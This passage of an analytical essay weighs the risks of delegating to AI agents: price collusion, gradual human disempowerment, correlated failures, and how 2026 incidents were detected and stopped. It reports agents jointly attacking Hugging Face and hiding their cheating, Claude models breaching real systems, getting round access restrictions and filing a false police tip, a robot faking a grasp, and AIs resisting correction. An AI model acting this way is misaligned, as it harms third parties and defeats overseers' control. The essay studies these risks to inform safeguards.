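Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, and with five sellers it did not develop. A difference in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This suggests that mixing stronger and weaker AIs may not be enough to prevent collusion. The agents may also have served their own firms well, since price-fixing harms customers.

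A few independent competitors can make a large difference. Keppo and colleagues cite research which found that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted a pricing algorithm. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) presents a similar theoretical result, in which a single human seller who follows a simple pricing rule can push the market price down, though not necessarily to the competitive level. This check lasts only while people can compete without an AI agent.

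Five sellers were too many to fix prices, yet about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together. This is probably because a seller profits by undercutting the others, whereas an agent would have gained nothing by reporting the attack. Some agents also considered reporting it but saw no way to do so. Developers could give agents a way to report one another, reward accurate reports, and have models from different companies check each other's work.

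Such rewards might work well against slacking and cheating. They would be less reliable against an attempt to seize power, because an agent would have to value the reward more than its share of whatever the others could take, and believe that people would still be able to provide the reward.

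## How modest gains to AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence

AI agents that never tried to seize power could still end up with most of it. Christiano gave this answer to Hanson, as Carlier and Davidson reported in 2020. When they asked whether the scenario implied extremely high rents, Christiano said it didn't. Proxies and influence-seeking would give AI systems interests that differ from people's, which would produce rents of an ordinary size. But the AIs would keep what they gained, and eventually they would have more influence over the future than people did. Most of the loss would come later, from how the AIs used that influence.

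Principal-agent models don't cover this kind of loss, because they measure what an agent gains from a task, not what it does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent whose rent is no larger than anyone else's, but who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal.

Hanson had read the original essay as about agency failure, and he stood by that reading in the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He said the fear of losing relative wealth was very old, whereas Christiano had presented a newer worry. This is a reasonable criticism of the essay, but the older fear could still be correct.

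Hanson and Christiano did agree about where AIs' wealth would come from. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners. Christiano said that becoming superhuman wouldn't by itself make computers rich, but rents would. The size of those rents therefore matters even if they are too small to make any single principal regret delegating.

### How a small share grows

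Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth and people own the other 99%. If the AIs' wealth grows faster than people's by a constant gap of *g* a year, then after *t* years people own

99*e*^(−*gt*)

times as much as the AIs. The two are equal when *t* = ln(99)/*g*. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, that takes about 153 years with a gap of 3 percentage points and 15 years with a gap of 30. The table assumes that people's own wealth grows by 2% a year.

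| | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AIs own 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Years until AIs own 50% | 153 | 15 |
| Years until AIs own 99% | 306 | 31 |
| People's wealth when AIs own 50% | 21 times the starting level | 1.4 times |
| People's wealth when AIs own 99% | 458 times the starting level | 1.8 times |

People get richer throughout, so they lose only relative to the AIs. The AIs' starting share matters less than the gap in growth rates. With a gap of 3 percentage points, AIs that started with 1% would draw level with people in 153 years, and AIs that started with 0.1% would take 230 years.

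AIs' wealth could grow faster than people's even if both earn the same return, because people spend some of theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn the same return and shares of wealth will freeze where they are. But if everyone earns 5% and people spend 3% of their wealth each year while AIs save everything, AIs' wealth will grow 3 percentage points faster per year.

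Ordinary rents would have a similar effect. Suppose people can earn 2% a year by managing their own money and could earn 5% with faithful AI managers. The actual managers keep 1% of their clients' wealth each year and reinvest it at 5%. The clients' wealth still grows by 4% a year, twice the rate without AI, so clients lose only a third of the extra growth that faithful managers would have brought. But after 68 years the AIs own half of all the wealth. People as a group could therefore lose most of their share even if Hanson's proportional scaling held and every client was right to employ a manager.

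The example assumes that AIs can own or direct wealth and save it, and that they act on goals of their own. None of these assumptions is certain. Carlier and Davidson point out that a system people switch off after each task can't carry its gains over to the next. AIs can't legally own property today, though this would matter less if an AI controlled a company's spending while a person owned the shares.

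Competition or taxes could also stop the process. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people can make more computing power quickly, so a growing supply of AIs might drive AI wages down to subsistence. If it didn't, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. In the table's slower case, where AIs earn 5%, a 60% tax on their returns would cut their growth to 2% and freeze the shares. In the faster case, where they earn 32%, the tax would have to be about 94% to do the same.

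Human wages probably wouldn't make up the difference. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. People would then depend on what they owned or what governments gave them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people might live well as rentiers, but probably wouldn't by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start.

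### Whether a smaller share is a catastrophe

A person with 458 times as much wealth as before might not care that AIs own the rest. Hanson's retirement comparison suggests this attitude, since people's savings would buy what he called "a comfortable if not central place". A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought this explained much of the dispute. Hanson mainly cared about the difference between a comfortable retirement and a breakdown of property rights, while Christiano cared more about the difference between that retirement and a future shaped by human values.

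Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so one party's gain in influence reduces another's. Whether this matters depends on what someone wants. A person who wants good food and medical care needs only a tiny part of a very rich world, but one who wants most of the universe to contain flourishing lives needs a large share, because resources used for something else can't also support those lives.

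Hanson and Christiano disagreed most concretely about space. Christiano argued that property rights in space are very weak, so people would probably lose their influence over the stars if AIs greatly outcompeted them, even if human output kept rising. Hanson replied that people haven't bothered to define such rights because they can hardly use them yet, and that people will work harder to define and protect these rights once they become valuable.

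In his reply, Hanson describes how property rights have often developed, but he assumes that people will still have enough influence at that point to shape the rules. If AIs did most of the exploring and building, they might write the rules too. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so people could keep secure title to the whole planet and still own almost none of the solar system's energy.

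There is also some doubt about whether people have any control to lose. Garfinkel argues that no generation has really chosen its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would follow, and nobody chose the modern world either. As long as competition is strong or societies drift at random, people don't get to choose. Garfinkel suggests three clearer versions of the worry:

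- Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- People might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and making some choices permanent.

As Garfinkel notes, any of these could happen even if AI systems behaved roughly as their users intended. The most direct reply, from a commenter, is that people could lose the *potential* to control their future without ever having had control. This seems right, but it makes the loss much harder to estimate, because the loss depends on whether people would have used that potential, for example by learning to coordinate.

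Another reply to Garfinkel is that human values change only within limits. Hunter-gatherers might have hated many things about modern cities, but they would have recognised friendship, curiosity and the care of children. Garfinkel agrees that human biology at least strongly favours some values and that AI systems need not share this bias. An AI transition could therefore turn out worse than earlier transitions, even if people were no less free to choose the outcome.

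A more hopeful view is that a decline in relative power needn't hurt anyone. Aristocrats lost much of their political power as industry grew, but many of their descendants live better than they did, and so do most other people. People and AIs with different goals could gain from trading with each other, and people who could no longer sell their labour could still sell land or live off investments. But aristocrats lost power to other humans, who had similar needs and eventually made laws that protected everyone. People would also need to earn about as high a return on their investments as AIs did, or their share of wealth would keep shrinking.

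If AIs have experiences that matter morally, their gains should count too. A second commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the disagreement is therefore partly about facts. Someone who values any conscious life that goes well may be happy with a future run by AIs, but only if the AIs are conscious and their lives go well.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs seek influence. They first released the argument in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* summarizes the argument that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because people are extremely useful to them, so we should expect these systems to serve people less well if human thinking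 stops being useful.

The argument begins with competition, which pushes firms to replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and firms that refuse lose business. Governments and armies face the same pressure, and so do people who make films or offer companionship. As AI takes over, people lose the leverage that has kept institutions responsive to their interests. Workers can't usefully strike, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less need to please voters.

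People could lose influence through a government's budget decisions without anyone wishing them harm. Suppose $10 billion spent on schools raises future wages by $40 billion. A 30% tax on wages would then return $12 billion, more than the schools cost. If AI can do most of the work, the same schools might raise wages by only $4 billion and return $1.2 billion. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would stop funding schools and subsidise data centres instead.

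Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures that reduce human influence in one social system would spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and the new laws would let them replace more workers. This could make it harder for people to use one system to protect their place in another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. Making each AI do what its developer intends would not be enough to stop this, because a company's AI could faithfully help the company replace workers and influence laws.

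*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If people on these teams let the assistants shape their judgements, the teams' work might express different values from work people did alone. The teams could still outcompete people working alone by being faster or more capable, so people would begin to lose cultural and economic influence while all the work was still credited to humans.

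States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. But it exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide their citizens with extensive public services, but very little political power. These two countries are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will become poor. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has avoided both outcomes.

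### The critics and their answers

Davidson gives the most detailed criticism. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. People who own capital would keep receiving income from it, and AIs could invest it for them. They would also buy most of what AIs produced, so they would strongly influence culture. Leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and only a few dozen of them would need to agree on a response. He guesses that *everyone* losing power, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

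This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose their influence. It offers much less reassurance about the billions of people who own little capital and don't run a country or an AI company. They could lose their influence exactly as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Davidson agrees that this is a real risk.

People can also keep formal control after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. This supports the idea that owners and presidents could keep their titles while AI-run organisations made the decisions. But English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's supporters executed one king in 1649 and a revolution drove out another in 1688, which gave later monarchs good reason to give way. If presidents and billionaires lost power to AIs in a similar way, it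 would look more like a conventional takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

Davidson also tried to construct the best case for the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build the leading AI systems, and hundreds of others sell products based on them. The systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people either. Customers like assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and many come to think it acceptable for AIs to spend resources on projects of their own. People who object tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so they own less of the economy each year. Everyone in the scenario has been warned, but they don't want to listen.

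In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), Kulveit responds to economists who expect property and markets to carry on much as before. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and it has value only while the state is willing and able to enforce it. If AIs own capital and spend it on their own goals, they become consumers too, and an economy could grow by serving them. He also questions whether people's preferences would remain their own. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by pointing out consequences or suggesting something new. AIs might be able to do the same to adults, in which case it would not help much that people do most of the buying.

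Kulveit also calculates that if a forecast relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and an error in any of them could reverse the result, the forecast holds in only 0.6% of cases. This is a good reason to distrust confident economic forecasts about AGI, though the calculation treats the assumptions as independent. It is also a reason to distrust the argument for gradual disempowerment. If that argument has four steps, each with a 60% chance of being right, it has a 13% chance of being right overall.

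In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more sociological objection that real people interpret what is happening, form movements and fight back. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. The course of events could then branch or reverse.

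Jedlička is right that the scenario needs an explanation of why resistance fails. But the history he draws on comes from societies that needed people to work and fight, and the worry is that societies will stop needing people for either. Resistance would be most effective early on, when a strike could still close a port, while 50 years later it might only lead to a conflict that people lose.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for AI agents to operate through companies with human owners. In reply to the charge that this would speed up disempowerment, it notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That reply covers people's legal powers, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether votes would still decide anything. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues overrate how well institutions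 serve people now. If so, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, but also weaker means of defending it.

### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they must never again have a realistic way to restore it. Both could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous. In the paper's worked example, a fall in humanity's share of the world's wealth to 1% would meet at most the first condition, because people could still recover if they were able to tax the AIs or switch them off.

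In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared misaligned AIs to bad employees, except that there might be ten of them for every human. He gave two reasons why people might not be able to replace them: nobody else could do the work as efficiently, and people might not know whether things were going well. By the time they found out, the AIs might have taken over the machinery people would need to delegate to someone else.

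Christiano thought that if alignment failed, the most likely outcome was a gradual drift in which people understood less and less of what was going on. He pictured a rich person whose orders somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. If people became really unhappy and tried to take back control, he expected something closer to violent conflict.

These reasons depend on AIs that work against people. There is a serious argument that Christiano's first part, about proxies, can't produce a permanent loss without them. Even if people become too dependent on AI to give it up, they may still be able to correct it. Banning social media would be very hard, for example, yet YouTube changed a recommendation system that had maximised clicks so that it also learns from what viewers say about the videos. A bad proxy would last forever only if something kept people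 from replacing it, and AIs that resist correction are the obvious candidate. Short-sighted incentives and disagreements about what has gone wrong can delay a remedy, but it is unclear why they would still prevent one centuries later.

This argument depends on the obstacles to regaining influence growing over time, because a loss won't be permanent if they stay as large as they are today. If people who have lost their influence have a 10% chance of regaining it in each decade, the chance that they still haven't done so after 500 years is about 0.5%. But if their chance of regaining it halves every decade, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there is an 81% chance that they never recover.

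The obstacles would grow if AIs defended their position, but they could also grow for other reasons. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate more because they are less efficient than AIs, lose the abilities they no longer use, and so find it ever harder to resist. Companies and governments that benefit from the arrangement might also become harder to challenge as they need fewer people. A bad proxy could therefore be locked in without resistance by AIs. Such resistance is still the clearest way for it to happen, because people could relearn lost skills from an AI that was willing to teach them.

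A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that AIs designed to accept correction would solve the problem. They would remove the most obvious obstacle to solving it, but it would still matter whose corrections they accepted. A company's AI might let the company change anything about it while helping to defeat every attempt by the public to change the company.

Davidson doubts that AIs would stay half-aligned for long. Millions of them, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, would be working on alignment for years while people slowly lost influence. If they were reasonably faithful, they would probably make progress and help to build more faithful successors. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AIs. He allows that the AIs might neither help much nor interfere, but thinks people would probably notice.

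He also thinks people can put off much of the work, because a gradual problem becomes easier to understand as it develops. The time available depends on how gradual the problem is. In the worked example, AIs take 73 years to go from owning a tenth of the world's wealth to owning half of it if the gap is 3 points, and about seven years if it is 30 points.

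## Scale, irreversibility and the chance to correct mistakes

An agent that serves its principal well in almost every year can still be a bad bargain if it might one day do damage that nobody can repair. To weigh the good years against that possibility, let *b* be the yearly benefit a faithful agent would bring, with λ, as before, the share the principal loses in an ordinary year. Each year there is also a chance *h* of an irreversible failure, which ends the benefit for good and costs the principal a further *D*. If the principal discounts future years at a rate *r*, delegating is worth

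((1 − λ)*b* − *hD*)/(*r* + *h*).

The numerator is the average gain in a year minus the average damage. Dividing by *r* alone would convert a permanent yearly income into a lump sum, and adding *h* accounts for the chance that the income has already stopped.

Suppose *b* is 100, λ is 20% and *r* is 3%.

| Yearly chance of irreversible failure (*h*) | Further cost of the failure (*D*) | Value of delegating |
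|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2,667 |
| 1% | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | −500 |

The ordinary loss is 20% in every row, so the principal can't decide from λ alone whether to delegate. If *D* is 10,000, even an agent with no ordinary losses would only break even.

Losing an ordinary income permanently could produce a *D* of 10,000. Suppose the principal also has an income of 300 a year that doesn't depend on the agent. At a discount rate of 3%, that income is worth 10,000, so a failure that destroyed it forever would cost that much. If the principal could put everything right within a year, the same failure would cost about 380, including the agent's lost work, and delegating would be worth about 2,540 instead of −500. For anyone who values influence over the future, *D* would also include the permanent loss of that influence, which was Christiano's main concern.

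Scale alone doesn't change whether delegation is worthwhile, because if *b* and *D* both grow tenfold, the value of delegating does too. The principal breaks even when *h* equals (1 − λ)*b*/*D*, which is 0.8% if *D* is 10,000. Delegation therefore becomes dangerous if *h* rises or if *D* grows faster than *b*, as it would if people gave AI systems control of things they already had.

Experience is a better guide to λ than to *h*. A principal can see a yearly shortfall of 20, but if *h* is 1%, they have a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster. They would need about 300 years without one to be 95% confident that *h* was below 1%. A thousand people using the same kind of agent could collect 300 years of experience in under four months, but this would be good evidence only if their agents failed independently.

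### When copies fail together

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year, and a year with more than 20 failures will occur less than once in 500 years. If they can only fail together, none fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other. The average is ten a year in both cases. But a society that could easily replace 20 agents might not be able to replace 1,000, especially if it needed some of them to repair the others.

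A common cause can be dangerous even if it explains few of the failures. Suppose that each year, each of 1,000 agents has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance that something disables all of them. People would still lose about ten agents a year on average, nearly all of them one at a time, and the record would look reassuring. But over a century, the chance of losing all of them at once would be nearly 10%.

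Copies of the same software do sometimes fail together. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The incident is also evidence that people can recover from such a failure, but fewer than 1% of Windows computers had crashed, and the technicians still had working machines and knew how to fix the others.

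Copies of an AI model can share a flaw from training, though the flaw may not appear in every run. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 210 such failures, which is far too many to be unrelated accidents.

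Using several different models would not remove every common cause of failure, because one human mistake can affect several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

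These incidents show how failures can share a cause, but they aren't examples of the collapse Christiano described. The four cases were spread over months, and nobody depended on the models for anything essential. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together, but most of them hadn't been put to work in the economy. The evidence that failures will be correlated is stronger than the evidence that people couldn't recover from them.

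### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expected people to notice most failures early and fix them. The AI taxi scheduler in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* is an easy case, because stranded passengers complain within minutes. Each missed trip does little harm, so *D* in the notation above is tiny even if failures are frequent.

In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson compared such problems to car crashes. Each crash is small and local, so people can wait to see crashes before working out how to prevent them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a weapon so dangerous that countries should agree not to build it. But he doubted that AI would present many problems that people had to solve before seeing any sign of them.

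Hanson also thought early work would accomplish little. Engineers can study how a nuclear plant might fail by asking what happens if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks, but only once they have a design. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would know too little to be useful, and would do better to leave their resources to later generations. He still saw a role for a dozen or perhaps 100 researchers to think about what might go wrong with AI, and for a system to track progress and warn people when it was time to do more.

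The argument relied on progress being gradual. Hanson expected human-level AI to need many small advances, as most technologies have, which would let people see roughly how far they had come. Even the record of the best locomotive of each period, he said, shows fairly smooth improvement. If human-level AI instead depended on a single breakthrough that was equally likely in any year, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a 0.5% chance of it happening next year, and Hanson agreed that this might justify preparing now.

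In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Surveys of AI researchers tended to give 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted them because researchers gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He put more trust in what experienced researchers said about the progress they had seen in their own specialities over 20 years.

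By December 2026 this forecast looks far too long. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that no human directed the individual steps of the attack on Hugging Face. AI may still take decades to learn every kind of human work. But Hanson used the forecast to argue that it was too early to prepare, and serious failures arrived within seven years.

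The mistaken forecast damages some parts of the case for waiting much more than others.

| Part of Hanson's case | Does it depend on AI being far off? | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved now will pay for more work later | Yes | At 5% a year, savings grow about 130-fold in a century but only 1.4-fold in seven years |
| It is too early to build up a field of researchers | Yes | Developers need those researchers now |
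| Failure analysis needs a concrete design | No | Researchers have real systems to study |
| Problems appear in a small form first | No | Many have, though nobody knows how many remain hidden |
| Progress comes in small steps | No | Small steps can still follow one another quickly |

Hanson's argument about designs now supports a great deal of safety work, because the systems he wanted to wait for exist. He said in 2019 that people should deal with concrete problems once they had them. Someone who accepted his reasoning but not his dates could have supported waiting in 2000 and urgent work in 2026.

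Gradual progress helps only if people can correct mistakes faster than the systems change. Suppose a developer takes three months to notice a dangerous habit in its AI agents. If the agents' capability doubles every year, they will be about 19% more capable by then. If it doubles every month, they will be eight times as capable. Progress could be perfectly smooth in both cases, so its speed matters too, and Hanson's evidence about locomotives bears mainly on smoothness.

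### Problems that trial and error can hide

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the opposing case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Like Hanson, he thinks most engineering works by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He expects people to survive if they can handle AI this way. He therefore thinks most of the danger lies in cases where the method fails, and that efforts to reduce the danger should focus on those cases.

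People could lose the chance to correct mistakes in two familiar ways. AI might improve too quickly for a second attempt, or a system might behave well until it can resist correction. Wentworth adds that the person watching may not know what danger looks like. For example, a medieval lord might see a more knowledgeable enemy run water through a pile of dung, then mix the result with charcoal and sulphur. This would look odd but harmless to him until the gunpowder exploded.

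Trial and error can also make problems harder to see. People who reward a system whenever its work looks good also reward mistakes they can't detect. In an early OpenAI experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated robot had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers spotted this trick, but if it had been slightly more convincing, they would have mistaken it for success. Each round of fixing visible faults can therefore leave a larger proportion of invisible ones.

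Wentworth's argument can hold even if trial and error will probably work for AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it works, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 6.8%, and 88% of it comes from the less likely case, in which trial and error fails. Halving the risk in that case would reduce the total by 3 percentage points, whereas halving it in the more likely case would reduce the total by 0.4 points.

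Hanson's point about designs is a reasonable answer to this. Work on problems that nobody can observe gets little feedback, so much of it may be wasted. In the example, such work would be the better use of effort only if it achieved more than about two-fifteenths as much as the same effort would on visible problems. Hanson's example of the year 1000 suggests it might achieve far less. But researchers in 2026 can work on the unfavourable case with real systems, for instance by planting a hidden fault in a model and checking whether their tests find it.

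The UN panel's brief partly supports both sides. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide their cheating, and the panel finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems conceal what they do. That is the kind of failure Wentworth had in mind. However, people found out before the damage was severe, as Hanson would have predicted. A list of discovered failures can't settle the matter because it omits undiscovered ones.

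### How long people took to notice

Some failures that developers reported in 2026 had gone unnoticed for months. On 18 July Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model used its form to submit a false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

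The model had instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nobody had told it not to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

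The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. That seems fair for the false tip, but Anthropic's monitoring did little to limit the harm, because the tip had already ended up as spam. If detectives had questioned an innocent person because of it, a correction 81 days later wouldn't have undone the harm.

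Anthropic had taken even longer to find one of its four more serious incidents. It first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed another set of records involving internet access, which it found only in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

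The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, though four is a small sample.

People could hardly have done this review themselves, since 9.2 million records at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. AI can therefore catch failures that people would miss, which fits Hanson's expectation that people would have AI on their side. But here one version of Claude was checking the work of other versions. If they shared a blind spot, the review could miss the failures most likely to occur together. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the search.

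### Stopping a system and undoing the damage

Once someone has noticed a failure, they still have to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that after a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

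An alert is of little use if it doesn't lead to action. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert at OpenAI that failed to trigger the expected shutdown. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has since built for stopping models. The system covers all the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, the models stop too, which is a sensible precaution because a fault then leads to lost working time instead of an unsupervised model.

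The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act. The false police tip went unreported for about 80 days, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The switch helps most when monitoring is also fast, and when a model does its damage over hours rather than in a single message. It can't retrieve data that has already left the company, or stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

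OpenAI could stop for eleven days without serious disruption because customers weren't relying on the models it was training. A hospital or an electricity network that depended on an AI system might do serious harm by switching it off for that long. Stopping is therefore likely to do more harm as people give AI more essential work, even if the switch works just as well. Keeping a simpler system ready to take over would reduce that harm, much as hospitals keep generators for power cuts.

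OpenAI no longer relies only on fixing problems as they appear. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The aim is a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A safety case resembles the failure analysis Hanson recommended for nuclear plants, except that the model's behaviour may change between the analysis and the end of training.

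Most of the known harm in these incidents was reversible. Companies can change stolen passwords, police can delete a false tip, and technicians can reinstall software. The July attack also did some permanent harm, since nobody can make data secret again once an intruder has read it. But this harm was limited, and an irreversible failure is not a catastrophe when *D* is small.

People also still controlled what they needed for the repairs. The agents ran on their developers' computers, and courts, police and engineers could work without them. A failure would be much harder to reverse if agents could keep copies of themselves running elsewhere, or if engineers needed those same agents to find the fault. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise warns that stopping the agents in July doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It doesn't estimate how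 likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

The panel also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Sharing reports could help one developer learn from another's small failure and avoid a larger one. Aviation authorities have long collected accident reports for this reason.

The value of such learning depends on how quickly it reduces *h*. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 1% a year, there is about a 63% chance of at least one within a century, and in the long run a failure is almost certain. If people learn enough from smaller failures to halve the yearly chance every decade, the chance that an irreversible failure ever happens is only about 18%. But if more capable systems add as much risk as the lessons remove, *h* does not change. The incidents of 2026 have prompted new safeguards, but nobody has measured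 whether *h* is rising or falling.
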